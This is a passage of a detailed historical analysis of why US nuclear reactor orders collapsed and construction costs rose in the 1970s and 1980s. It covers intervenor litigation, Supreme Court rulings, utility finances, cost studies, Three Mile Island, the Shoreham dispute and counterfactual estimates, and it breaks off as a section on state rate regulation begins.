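The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Utility Announces Cancellation of Bailly Nuclear Station* (1981) reports that the company blamed rising costs and delays caused by intervenors and regulatory requirements. The company had completed less than 1% of the plant. A later Indiana appeals court opinion, *Citizens Action Coal. v. No. Ind. Pub. Serv* (Neal, 1984), gives similar reasons for the cancellation and puts the company's spending at $205.7 million. Power Magazine values the whole project at $1.8 billion and says the Supreme Court halted the plant, although the order came from the NRC.

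Litigation probably did more damage at Bailly than at most plants, but it may not have been decisive. The company had planned to build the reactor in 68 months, while Lynch and colleagues expected five similar plants to take 95 to 134 months. By 1981 the company did not expect to finish before late 1989, and utilities were cancelling many reactors that had faced no comparable court case. Because the halt came early, little had been built, and the company could still abandon the reactor for a fraction of what it would have cost to finish.

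### What intervenors gained

Licensing boards almost never refused a licence. A board first denied an operating licence to a commercial reactor in January 1984, at Byron in Illinois, and the NRC licensed that plant later the same year after further hearings. Opponents achieved most of what they did in other ways.

Some intervenors used the threat of delay to win a settlement. In 1971 intervenors at the Palisades plant in Michigan dropped their case after the utility promised to install cooling towers and reduce radioactive discharges. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, utilities had resisted the cost of cooling towers and ponds but came to prefer it to litigation, postponed plants and a poor reputation. By 1971 most new plants planned for inland waters included such systems.

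These settlements made reactors cleaner and more expensive. Estimates of how much intervenors added to costs vary, partly because regulators might have demanded some of the same changes anyway. At Bailly, for instance, the staff had stopped the company from using the new piling methods well before the court granted opponents a hearing.

Delay was most useful to intervenors who wanted no reactor at all. The lawyers in the Bailly fee claim said openly that they had worked since 1974 to prevent construction. They considered the cancellation a victory, although no licensing board had ruled that the plant was unsafe.

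### The Supreme Court narrows the route

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously held that judges could not impose procedures on the agency that Congress had not required. The case began with a reactor in Vermont whose opponents wanted its licence to take account of the waste it would produce. The AEC had dealt with waste from all reactors in a general rule, after a hearing in which it did not let opponents cross-examine witnesses. The appeals court in Washington had found that procedure inadequate, and the Supreme Court reversed its decision.

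The same judgment dealt with the Midland plant in Michigan, whose opponents said the agency should have considered energy conservation as an alternative. The Court replied that intervenors had to explain such an objection clearly enough for the agency to examine it. It also held that the environmental law required agencies to follow a procedure but did not dictate the result. Congress had chosen to try nuclear power, the Court said, and courts could not reverse that choice while reviewing a licence.

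The Supreme Court sided with the NRC again in two 1983 rulings. In *Metropolitan Edison*, residents near Three Mile Island argued that the NRC should consider the psychological harm of restarting the undamaged reactor there. The Court held that the NRC did not have to, because harm caused by fear of an accident was too remote from any physical change in the environment. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Court upheld an NRC rule requiring licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. It accepted that the assumption was uncertain but held that judges should defer to the agency on such scientific predictions.

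These decisions came too late to explain the end of the boom, which came while the lower courts were still sympathetic to intervenors.

### California's condition on waste

States had more freedom than intervenors to restrict reactors if they chose the right legal grounds. In 1969 Minnesota tried to limit a reactor's radioactive discharges to about 3% of what the AEC allowed. Federal courts struck down the limit because only the federal government could regulate radiation hazards, and the Supreme Court affirmed the result in 1972.

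California's legislature avoided the problem in 1976 by basing its waste law for new reactors on the cost and reliability of electricity. It passed the law shortly before a referendum on much tougher restrictions, which voters rejected by about two to one. The law exempted reactors already under construction. One planned plant, Sundesert, needed the state's approval, and its owner, San Diego's electric utility, abandoned it in 1978 after failing to get an exemption.

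The utilities that challenged the law won in the trial court and lost on appeal. The Supreme Court upheld the waste condition in April 1983. It accepted the economic argument that without a disposal site, spent fuel could fill a reactor's storage pools and force it to shut down, leaving customers to pay for an idle plant. The Court reasoned that the NRC's view that reactors could operate safely did not settle whether they were a sensible investment, and that Congress had not told states to promote nuclear power regardless of the consequences. Two of the nine justices would have let a state refuse new reactors even for safety reasons.

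The Court declined to search for the legislators' real motives. It also did not rule on a separate provision on temporary storage at individual plants, because nobody yet knew how the state would apply it. Reactor owners have since kept plants running by adding storage on site. This weakens California's economic argument, but the state did not have to prove that argument correct. Less than seven weeks after this ruling, in *Baltimore Gas*, the same Court let the NRC assume that buried waste would do no harm. A federal licensing board therefore had to treat the waste problem as solved when it weighed a reactor's environmental effects, while California could refuse to approve the same reactor because no solution yet existed.

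## Why US reactor orders stopped before Three Mile Island

When the Supreme Court upheld California's law in April 1983, no US utility had ordered a reactor for more than four years. Orders had collapsed more than four years before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when part of a reactor core melted. The accident therefore cannot have started the decline, though people often blame it.

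### The collapse of 1974

Utilities still ordered 28 reactors in 1974, but they were already cancelling and deferring earlier orders. By the end of September, they had cancelled nine reactors and deferred 70, according to the AEC's last yearly report on the industry, quoted in Davis (2019), *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The deferrals covered about half of all nuclear projects. Utilities ordered only 13 more reactors by the end of 1978, and they eventually cancelled these along with the 28 from 1974.

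The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts 100 reactors that utilities cancelled between 1972 and 1982, 52 of them by the end of 1978. The official count for 1974 to 1978 is 45, although Penney's *Who Killed Nuclear Energy and How to Revive It* (2022) gives 80. Until 1980 utilities cancelled only reactors they had not started to build, which kept their losses fairly small.

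The accident may still have helped make the stop permanent. Orders had slumped once before, in the late 1960s, and then climbed to a record. In January 1978 Montgomery and Quirk left open whether the new slump was another pause in the cycle or the end of the market. Nobody can know whether orders would have recovered without the accident.

### The reasons utilities gave

The Energy Information Administration's contractor took the reasons for the more expensive cancellations from state commission decisions and asked the utilities about the rest.

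| Reason given | Reactors, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 52 |
| Difficulty in raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused a certificate | 6 |

Most cancellations had more than one reason, and the study warns that counting the reasons does not show which mattered most. Utilities also had an incentive to blame the economy or the regulators rather than their own management, because state commissions would decide how much of the loss customers had to repay. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a federal report, likewise lists slower demand growth first and financing second, followed by a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system.

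The reasons for cancelling reactors changed over time. Six of the seven reactors cancelled in 1972 had problems with their sites or their cooling water. Residents expected one of them, in New York, to warm Cayuga Lake. Falling demand and lack of money became common reasons in 1974. Utilities mentioned cheaper alternatives mostly in the later years.

### Demand stopped doubling every ten years

US electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. These figures come from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress.

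This difference in growth has a large effect over the time it takes to build a reactor. Suppose a utility has a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts. Ten years later, peak demand would be about 19,900 megawatts if it grew 7.1% a year, but only about 12,900 if it grew 2.6% a year. At the slower rate, the utility would need seven fewer large reactors.

The change began with the Arab oil embargo of late 1973. It raised the price of the fuel that many power stations burned, and the higher costs raised customers' bills and helped cause a recession. The real price of electricity had fallen for 20 years, but between 1970 and 1982 it rose about 4% a year. Most utilities had forecast demand by extending the past trend, without considering how customers would respond to higher prices, and from 1974 they lowered their forecasts every year.

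Utilities were finishing plants begun before the slowdown, so they ended up with far more capacity than they needed. Their reserve margin, the amount by which planned capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to a high of about 37%.

Slower growth explains why utilities needed fewer power stations, but not why they gave up on nuclear ones in particular. Over 11 years, they cancelled 100 reactors but only 39 plants that burned coal, oil or gas. In 1982 they were still planning to complete about 43 gigawatts of coal plants between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11 gigawatts of nuclear plants.

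Utilities stopped ordering reactors partly because a coal plant took about five years to build and a reactor took much longer, so a utility that chose coal could wait for a better demand forecast. The Energy Information Administration pointed out that even with lower demand, a new reactor could pay for itself in regions that still burned a lot of oil or gas by replacing that fuel. It thought that many of the cancelled reactors would have saved customers money in the long run, but utilities first had to find the money to build them.

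### Utilities ran short of money

At the start of the 1970s, almost 80% of electric utilities had one of the two highest credit ratings. By the early 1980s, none had the highest and fewer than a quarter had the second highest. Meanwhile, yearly spending on new plants rose from about $10 billion to more than $28 billion, and utilities had to raise over two-thirds of it from outside investors.

Selling new shares had become a poor way to raise money. In 1981 utility shares sold on average for 70% of their book value, which is the investment behind each share in the company's accounts. If a utility with 100 shares, each backed by $100 of investment, sold 50 more at $70, it would have $13,500 of investment behind 150 shares, or $90 each. A utility's permitted profit depended on its rate base, so each such sale reduced existing shareholders' earnings, and managers could protect them by building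 less.

High interest rates and inflation hurt reactors more than other power plants, because reactors cost more and took longer to finish. Some of the trouble came before the oil embargo. Montgomery and Quirk note that a Georgia utility deferred two reactors in March 1973 because it could not get a price increase.

The utilities' lack of money was therefore partly a regulatory problem. A commission that wanted a reactor could have let the utility charge enough to pay for it. But commissions already faced customers angry about rising bills, and a large reactor would have raised bills further for years before saving customers money.

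### The Washington default

The best-known financial failure of the period was the Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of publicly owned utilities in the Pacific Northwest that set out to build five reactors. It had no shareholders, so it sold bonds, which electricity customers were expected to repay through their bills. Penney blames much of the failure on the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the region's dams, because it persisted with the reactors when other utilities were giving up on theirs.

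The plan depended on demand growing as fast as it had in the past. Forecasts for the western power grid, which also includes California, fell steadily after 1972:

| Forecast made in | Period covered | Expected growth in peak demand per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1973–1978 | 8.7% |
| 1975 | 1976–1985 | 6.2% |
| 1977 | 1978–1987 | 5.3% |
| 1979 | 1980–1989 | 4.5% |
| 1981 | 1982–1991 | 2.8% |

The 1975 forecast was for demand to grow 6.2% a year, or about 82% in ten years, but by 1981 the forecast had fallen to 2.8% a year, or about 32% in ten years. Expected ten-year growth had dropped by about 60% in less time than it took to build a reactor.

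Meanwhile, the estimated cost of the five reactors rose above $24 billion. The agency had to keep selling bonds until the reactors could earn money, and as it borrowed more, customers would have to buy more electricity at higher prices. Voters passed a measure requiring their approval for new bonds, but a federal appeals court struck it down.

Investors were harder to overrule. In 1982 the agency could not sell enough bonds to go on, and it abandoned Unit 4 at 25% complete and Unit 5 at 17%. According to *THE BIG PICTURE* (Patel 2018), abandoning them led the agency to default on $2.2 billion of bonds. Penney puts the sum at $2.5 billion. OTA reports that the agency also suspended Unit 1, which was 60% complete and had already cost $2.1 billion. The agency finished only one of the five reactors, in 1984.

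The default came too late to explain why orders stopped, but the same combination of lower demand and higher costs had troubled other utilities since 1974. Most of them gave up on their reactors earlier, before construction began. The Supply System could raise its prices more freely than a private company could, which probably let it continue longer and lose more money.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had no such trouble borrowing. It still cancelled four reactors in 1982, after aluminium plants in the region had closed and electricity demand had weakened. Two of them, at Phipps Bend in Tennessee, had cost it about $1.2 billion. This suggests that a fall in demand could be enough to stop a reactor even when money was available.

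### Reactors lost their advantage over coal

In 1974, electricity from reactors already in service was still cheaper than electricity from coal plants. Montgomery and Quirk calculated that reactors completed in 1973 produced electricity for 1.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1974, including construction costs, compared with 1.84 cents for coal plants of the same age. The AEC maintained in its report for 1974 that a reactor could cost 40% more than expected and still compete with coal.

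But a utility's board had to consider what the next reactor would cost. For reactors ordered in 1975, the average estimate was about $700 per kilowatt, well above the cost of any reactor completed that year. Boards had also learned that such estimates were usually too low. A research institute for state utility regulators found that the cost of nuclear plants had risen by an average of nearly 18% a year over the previous decade, doubling about every four years (NRRI 1980).

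Much of that was ordinary inflation. OTA gives the example of a plant that takes 12 years to build while general prices rise by 7% a year, the prices of nuclear labour and parts rise by 9%, and the utility pays 12% interest. Its final cost is 233% above its overnight cost, but only 48% above it after removing general inflation. Building the same plant in eight years would reduce the real cost by about 12%. If the plant itself stayed the same, delay therefore added less to its real cost than the unadjusted figures suggest.

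It did not stay the same. Engineers' estimates for typical plants, together with surveys of plants under construction, show how much more work and material each unit of capacity came to need:

| | Earlier plants | Later plants |
|---|---|---|
| Building workers' hours per kilowatt | 3.5 (construction started in 1967) | 21.6 (completion due 1982–1985) |
| Engineering and field staff hours per kilowatt | 1.3 (1967) | 9.2 (1980) |
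| Feet of cable per megawatt | 2,000 (1971) | about 5,000 (completion due 1982–1985) |

New safety rules account for some of this directly. Earthquake rules required shock-absorbing pipe supports that cost many thousands of dollars in place of simple ones that cost a few hundred. Other costs came from proving that the work met the rules. In one case, steel supports for nuclear plants cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for other buildings, and quality-control procedures accounted for nearly all of the difference. When work failed inspection, workers had to redo it.

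The later figures include changes made after Three Mile Island, so they overstate what utilities faced in 1974. They also include the effects of poor planning. Among 16 plants due for completion between 1982 and 1986, construction labor ranged from 15 to 33 hours per kilowatt, although all had the same federal regulator.

### What the cost studies found

In 1974, a team from Harvard and MIT led by I. C. Bupp published one of the first statistical studies of reactor costs. It found that reactors that took longer to get a construction permit tended to cost more, but those that took longer to build did not. The team suggested that a long review was a sign of stricter design changes, or that utilities paid extra to make up the lost time. It concluded that opponents had used licensing to raise the price of a reactor to what they believed was its true cost to society. According to Multinational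 Monitor (1986), the team also found that construction costs were rising two to three times as fast for nuclear plants as for coal plants.

In their 1978 study at the California Institute of Technology, Montgomery and Quirk doubted that opponents deserved so much of the blame, because permits were also taking much longer when nobody objected. They used cost reports from utilities and federal agencies, and traced the history of 64 applications for construction permits filed between 1966 and 1970. They avoided elaborate statistics because there were few reactors and each was different.

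They calculated that general increases in construction prices and interest rates would have raised the cost per kilowatt of newly completed reactors by about 60% between 1972 and 1976. The cost actually rose by 136%. They attributed the difference, about a third of the 1976 cost, mainly to the new requirements that intervenors had won.

The role Montgomery and Quirk gave to intervenors is open to question. Intervenors won the Calvert Cliffs case, but it rested on a law Congress had written. The agency's staff and its expert committee often raised the same safety problems as the opponents, and Montgomery and Quirk acknowledge that some delays might have happened without any intervention. Their evidence links rising costs to new requirements more firmly than it links those requirements to intervenors.

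Mooz (1978), at the RAND Corporation, used regression on data from 39 reactors to estimate how cost varied with each factor while the others stayed fixed. Adjusted for inflation, costs rose by about $140 per kilowatt each year, and plants with cooling towers cost more. The yearly increase includes the effects of everything that changed over time, such as new rules, larger workforces and more complicated designs, so it doesn't explain why costs rose.

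In a larger study in 1981, the energy consultant Charles Komanoff examined 46 reactors completed between 1971 and 1978. He removed interest as well as inflation from their costs. OTA grouped his results by the date of the construction permit, because groups based on completion date contain too many delayed plants. In 1982 dollars, reactors with permits from about 1967 cost $400 to $500 per kilowatt, and those with permits from 1970 and 1971 cost $900 to $1,300. Most of the second group were finished between 1976 and 1978, so real costs had doubled before the accident. Doubling the size of a reactor reduced its overnight cost per kilowatt by only about 13%, and larger reactors took longer to build, which cancelled most of that saving.

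Even the correction for inflation is disputed. Bupp and Komanoff both used the Handy-Whitman index, which tracks the cost of building power plants. Montgomery and Quirk objected that the index is partly based on the cost of nuclear plants. Dividing nuclear costs by it removes some of the increase the studies were supposed to explain, so the real rise may have been larger.

Komanoff later studied plants due for completion in the 1980s and found that the most expensive, Shoreham on Long Island, would cost more than four times as much per kilowatt as the cheapest, McGuire in North Carolina. Each site that a utility had already developed reduced the cost of its next plant by 8% to 10%. Plants in the Northeast cost 30% to 40% more than others, mainly because wages were higher and the building season was shorter.

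Komanoff's figures don't fit well with either side of a continuing dispute over rising reactor costs. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* describes critics' claim that reactors inevitably become more expensive as an industry builds more of them. The institute, which supports nuclear power, considered the evidence inconclusive because most of it came from the United States and France. Its later article, *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, blames regulation more than the failure to build one standard design. In Komanoff's figures, individual companies learned to build more cheaply while the industry's average cost rose, and regulation alone can't easily explain a fourfold cost difference between plants under the same federal agency.

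Comparing similar plants gives a better idea of what changing rules cost. Florida Power & Light built two reactors at St. Lucie that were meant to be identical apart from regulatory changes and some improvements in management. The second, finished in 1983, cost about 50% more in real terms than the first, finished in 1976. A Chicago utility's plant at Byron was expected to cost about 90% more than its earlier plant at Zion. But the later plants also had to meet rules introduced after Three Mile Island.

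### Why the causes are hard to separate

New requirements and longer construction usually came together, which limits what any regression can show. Suppose that a reactor's real cost is

Cost = a + bR + cT

where R is the amount of new regulation, T is the extra construction time, and b and c are what each adds to the cost. If every new requirement also causes a fixed delay, then T = kR, and the equation becomes

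Cost = a + (b + ck)R

We can estimate the total, b + ck, from the data, but not how much of it comes from the requirements themselves and how much from the delay. At real plants, delay does not rise in exact proportion to requirements, but with only 39 or 46 plants the separate estimates are still uncertain. General inflation is easier to adjust for, although people dispute which index to use.

A utility that expected less demand or could not borrow might also slow construction deliberately, and the delay could then be wrongly blamed on regulation. A study for the electricity industry's research institute, which OTA describes, tried to identify these cases. Reactors with permits from 1971 to 1974 took an average of about 120 months from permit to operation. Those without a long deliberate delay took only about ten months less than those with one. Deliberate slowing therefore explains little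 of why this group took so long, though it may have mattered more at individual plants.

### Did opponents arrive too late?

Jack Devanney, a writer who favours nuclear power, argues that the anti-nuclear movement cannot have stopped reactor orders because it barely existed before they ended. He dates the first protest against nuclear power in general to 1975, at Wyhl in West Germany, and says earlier protests concerned the local effects of particular plants. In 1976, voters in about half a dozen US states rejected activists' proposals to halt reactor construction, all by wide margins. Polls showed Americans favouring new reactors by about two to one until 1978. By then, in Devanney's view, rising costs had already made reactors uneconomic.

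Devanney's dates are persuasive about mass protest, but opponents could sue without a mass movement. A court decided the Calvert Cliffs case in 1971, and the hearings on core cooling began in 1972. Opponents contested six of the 13 applications for construction permits filed in 1966, and nine of the 12 filed in 1970. A few lawyers and scientists could change the rules for every reactor while most of the public still supported nuclear power. If those rules raised costs, opponents were partly responsible for the costs that Devanney blames.

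The defeats of 1976 were also partial, because California still had its new waste law. The Energy Information Administration links that law to the cancellation of four planned reactors.

Some evidence also suggests that local attitudes affected costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build where people and policies were more pro-environment, while coal plants did not. The comparison with coal makes it less likely that high local wages explain the whole pattern. But the study did not directly measure opposition to each plant, and it describes its findings as only suggestive.

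The argument that opponents stopped reactor orders is weakest for 1974, when licensing was getting faster. The AEC reported that it had cut the time needed to issue a construction permit to 19 months, and it issued 23 permits, equalling its highest total for any year. Opponents had probably helped to make reactors more expensive by then, but no court order or licensing dispute covered the 70 reactors that utilities deferred between January and September. Those utilities all faced less demand than they had planned for and more difficulty in borrowing.

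## The licensing pause and new rules after Three Mile Island, 1979–1989

By the time of the accident, US utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, but they still had 94 under construction. Most of the accident's harm to the nuclear industry fell on those unfinished plants.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators could not clearly tell from the control panel what was wrong. They cut the emergency water to a trickle, and about half of the reactor core melted. Some 144,000 people left the area over five days, many of them after the NRC's chairman began to worry that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode. The bubble contained too little oxygen to burn, and the containment building held. According to the NRC's history, fewer than 20 curies of radioactive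 iodine escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor, and studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

### The licensing pause

After the accident the NRC stopped issuing licences. It began to allow fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980, after 11 months. In August 1980, 17 months after the accident, it issued a full-power licence to North Anna 2 in Virginia. Over the next nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors.

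Utilities could keep building during the pause, so it directly delayed only the few reactors that were nearly ready to start. At 12% interest, a finished reactor that waited the full 17 months would have cost about 19% more.

Both houses of Congress voted against ordering a halt of their own. In July 1979 the Senate voted 57 to 34 against a six-month moratorium on new construction permits, according to the Senate scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group. The House rejected a similar proposal by 254 votes to 135 in November. The League's *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979) calls the House proposal partly symbolic, because the NRC had already stopped issuing permits and at most eight plants were close to requesting one.

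President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the plant's equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not made mistakes. It criticised the utility, the industry and the NRC, and recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

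The Kemeny Commission could not agree on a moratorium. *Supplemental Views* (Kemeny, 1979) describes a proposal to stop new construction permits until the president and Congress had considered the inquiry's recommendations. Six members voted for it, four voted against and two abstained, which left it one vote short. Eight of the twelve members supported at least one of three versions of a halt, but they disagreed about the conditions.

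In December, Carter endorsed the NRC's pause but asked the agency to end it within six months (Carter, 1979, *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*). He argued against a lengthy moratorium because the country depended on imported oil. He kept the five-member commission, gave its chairman more authority and accepted nearly all of the inquiry's other recommendations. The NRC resumed issuing low-power licences by his deadline, but did not resume full-power ones until more than two months after it.

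The licensing pause was declared and had a known purpose, but it was too short to explain three decades without new reactors. The NRC had received its last construction permit application in 1978, so utilities had no new projects waiting for the pause to end.

### The action plan

The new safety rules lasted much longer than the pause. On 30 October 1980 the NRC's staff collected every requirement approved by then in one document, *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements*, usually known as NUREG-0737. It applied to operating reactors as well as those under construction.

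Many of the requirements dealt with the operators. The NRC made their training and examinations stricter and encouraged utilities to use simulators. Each shift also needed a technical adviser, an engineer who could help the crew understand an unusual event. The NRC's *Task I.A* explains that complicated disturbances place high demands on the people in the control room.

Utilities also had to review the design of their control rooms and install a safety parameter display, a screen that shows the plant's most important safety readings together. These requirements took years to settle. In 1983 Eisenhut, the NRC's head of licensing, explained the displays and the control-room reviews again in a letter to the utilities, *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements*. The NRC let each utility negotiate a reasonable schedule for the work but wanted the displays without delay. According to the NRC's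 *Task I.D*, its staff later checked 57 reactors and found that a large share of the displays did not meet the requirements. The agency sent utilities those findings in 1989, ten years after the accident.

The emergency rules required each utility to prepare a plan with state and local police, fire and civil defence authorities to protect everyone within ten miles of the plant. The NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency would test the plan. The NRC had no power to make states or counties take part, and it knew that a government could try to block a reactor by refusing.

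The accident showed that nobody had collected reports of similar malfunctions at other plants before 1979 and passed on the lessons. Even so, the industry came to regard many of the new requirements as excessive. In 1994 a report for its main lobby group accused the NRC of pricing nuclear power out of the market. Ivan Selin, the NRC's chairman at the time, accepted that the agency had contributed to rising operating and maintenance costs.

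### Why a backfit costs more in a half-built plant

While a control room exists only on paper, moving an instrument panel means changing some drawings. Once workers have installed the panel, they have to disconnect its cables, remove it, reroute the cables and test everything again. Inspectors then have to approve the new work. If the change holds up the rest of the project, the utility also pays interest on everything it has already spent:

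Cost of a backfit = new work + removal of old work + S × (e^(rd) − 1)

Here S is the money spent so far, r is the annual interest rate and d is the delay in years. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $1 billion, and a change requires $5 million of new work. If the old work is already in place, removing it costs another $5 million and the project loses three months. At 12% interest, the costs in millions of dollars are:

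| Stage of the plant | New work | Removal | Interest on earlier spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Half-built | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Finished, waiting for its licence | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 |

These figures are illustrative. A builder who could make the change while other work continued would avoid most of the interest, but one who had to keep paying idle workers would spend more than the table shows.

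Unclear rules made matters worse. A utility that installed a safety display in 1981 risked having to replace it after the 1983 clarification, but waiting could delay its licence. Utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, so the new rules applied only to plants already ordered or built, where changes were expensive.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company received its construction permit for the Shoreham reactor, on the north shore of Long Island, in 1973. The plant was nearly complete when the emergency planning rules gave its opponents a new way to stop it.

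In February 1983 Suffolk County, where the reactor stood, concluded that no plan could protect its residents in a serious accident and withdrew from emergency planning. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, took the same position. State officials argued that nobody could evacuate Long Island, whose roads to the mainland all run west through New York City. The plant's supporters replied that the rules covered only the ten-mile zone and that an accident would probably require action in just part of it.

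The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and do other work normally done by the police. In 1985 a state court ruled that a private company had no authority to do this. The NRC gave Shoreham a low-power licence that year, which let the company test the reactor but not sell a useful amount of electricity.

Courts had already ruled against Minnesota that states could not regulate radiation hazards. New York refused to plan for a reactor accident, which gave it much of the control over safety that it lacked under federal law.

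The NRC tried to close this gap in 1988 with its "realism rule". Under the rule, the NRC assumed that state and local officials would do their best to protect people in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand, so if they refused to plan, federal officials could assess the utility's own plan. The NRC used the rule to license Seabrook in 1990, although Massachusetts, part of which lay within ten miles of the plant, had refused to cooperate. Governor Michael Dukakis had refused largely because of the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union.

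In February 1989, Shoreham's owner agreed with the state not to operate the reactor in return for concessions, mainly on the prices it could charge. The NRC still issued a full-power licence that April, but the company never ran the reactor commercially. It had spent more than $5 billion on the plant, and state regulators had already refused to let it recover part of that from customers.

The two outcomes probably differed largely because of who controlled the utility's income. New York set the Long Island company's prices, so the state could offer it terms for abandoning its plant. Massachusetts had no such power over Seabrook's main owner, a New Hampshire company, and New Hampshire officials helped write an emergency plan.

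The low-power tests had left Shoreham's reactor radioactive, and paying to dismantle it was another problem. Reactor owners normally save for dismantling while a plant earns money, but Shoreham had earned almost nothing.

### Late plants and cancelled plants

*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that utilities finished 52 of the 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident and cancelled the other 42. It also lists 32 reactors abandoned during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.

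Hultman and Koomey (2013) emphasise instead that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex reply that even more came between 1979 and 1984, including three-quarters of the cancellations of plants already under construction. The figures are compatible because most of the earlier cancellations involved reactors that utilities had not started to build.

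Some of that shift would have happened without an accident. A reactor ordered in 1973 might exist only as a design in 1975 and be half-built by 1981. With no new orders coming in, more of the reactors left to cancel were already under construction. Utilities also stopped building some plants for reasons unrelated to safety. In 1988, the TVA halted two reactors at Bellefonte, Alabama, one 88% complete and the other 58%, because demand had fallen. It had spent about $2.5 billion on them, according to POWER's *NRC Extends Bellefonte Construction Permit, Issues Conditions for North Anna Restart*.

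Build times grew from the AEC's average of 7.5 years in 1973 to about ten years for reactors with construction permits from 1971 to 1974. Most of those reactors were still unfinished in March 1979, so the new rules must have caused some of the delay.

Comparing plants finished before and after the accident exaggerates the change in build times. Suppose utilities begin three reactors in 1973, and these take 5, 8 and 12 years. The first opens in 1978 and the others in 1981 and 1985. The average build time is 5 years for reactors finished before the accident and 10 years for those finished after it, even if the accident delayed nothing, because a reactor begun in 1973 could open after 1979 only if it was slow to build.

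Comparing individual plants can also mislead. In Patel's list of plant dates, Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania and Diablo Canyon 1 in California received their permits within three months of each other in 1968. Peach Bottom 2 began commercial operation in 1974 and Diablo Canyon 1 in 1985. But much of Diablo Canyon's delay came from an offshore earthquake fault that geologists had found, and from errors in the plant's earthquake supports that the utility discovered in 1981.

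Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 was shut down for refuelling at the time of the accident. The NRC did not allow it to restart until 1985, two years after the Supreme Court ruled that the agency need not consider psychological harm to residents.

### A United States without the accident

In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey disputes the common view that the industry would have grown in the 1980s if regulators had reacted less strongly. Poberejsky and Gex defend a version of that view, estimating that without the accident and the response to it, the United States would have had about 200 more reactors by 2020.

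They use a method called synthetic control. It builds an imaginary United States out of other countries, giving each country a weight so that the combination follows the real US reactor count as closely as possible up to 1979. The estimated effect of the accident in year t is then

Effect(t) = actual US reactors(t) − weighted total of other countries' reactors(t)

The main assumption is that the combination of countries would have continued to match the United States without the accident. Poberejsky and Gex left out Belgium, Spain and Sweden, which also cut back their nuclear programmes, because the accident might have influenced them too. The remaining comparison countries included France, Japan and the Soviet Union.

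| Year | Actual US reactors | Synthetic US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 | −29 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 | −3 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 | 85 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 | 120 |
| 2010 | 105 | 295 | 190 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 | 188 |

The early counts seem to include reactors that utilities were still building and later finished.

The synthetic United States is a poor match for the real one before the accident. During the 1970s the synthetic country gained 67 reactors and the real one gained 41, so the real country was already falling behind its comparison group before 1979. The gap grew much faster in the 1980s.

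The lack of new orders explains more of the shortfall than the abandoned reactors do. If utilities had finished all 42 reactors they abandoned after the accident, and all were still running in 2020, they would make up less than a quarter of the 188 missing reactors. The other 146 would have required new orders, and utilities cancelled every order they placed after 1973.

Poberejsky and Gex argue that demand for reactors had not suddenly weakened, since utilities were building 94 of them and went on to complete more than half. But a utility that has already paid for half a reactor compares only the remaining cost with the alternatives, so it may sensibly finish a plant even if it would not order another.

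The choice of countries also raises the estimate. Carter pointed out in 1979 that many US allies had to rely more on nuclear power because they lacked America's coal, oil and gas. They had a stronger reason to keep building, so they are a doubtful guide to what US utilities would have done. Leaving out three countries that cut back raises the estimate further.

The study's largest estimates also assume that reactors would have kept getting bigger without the accident. Patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year to around 30 in 1980. Poberejsky and Gex found that the size of new reactors had risen and fallen with these patents, and calculated that without the accident a new reactor in 2020 would have had a capacity of about 4,000 megawatts instead of 1,250. Total US nuclear capacity would have been about 450 gigawatts, nearly five times the actual figure.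 They estimated that this would have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020 by replacing fossil fuels. The estimate falls to 1.2 million if the additional reactors are built but new reactors do not get bigger.

The link between patents and reactor size is weak evidence for this. The patents are in a separate category from those for reactors and power plants, and the category includes batteries that run on radioactive decay. In the same calculation, reactor patents had no clear relationship with reactor size. Poberejsky and Gex acknowledge that the causal effect of patents on capacity is extremely difficult to estimate.

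The accident may still have made a recovery harder by turning the public against new reactors. A poll taken afterwards was the first to find more Americans opposing them than supporting them, and in May 1986, just after Chernobyl, 78% opposed them.

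## State regulators' refusal to let utilities recover reactor costs, 1978–1992

When utilities finished the delayed reactors of the 1970s, they asked their customers to pay for them. Kansas Gas and Electric wanted to raise its prices by 95% to cover its 47% share of a single reactor, Wolf Creek. Utilities could count on passing overruns on to their customers during the boom, but in the 1980s state commissions began refusing to let them pass on part of the cost.

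### How a utility earns its money

A commission sets a utility's prices so that they should bring in a certain revenue each year:

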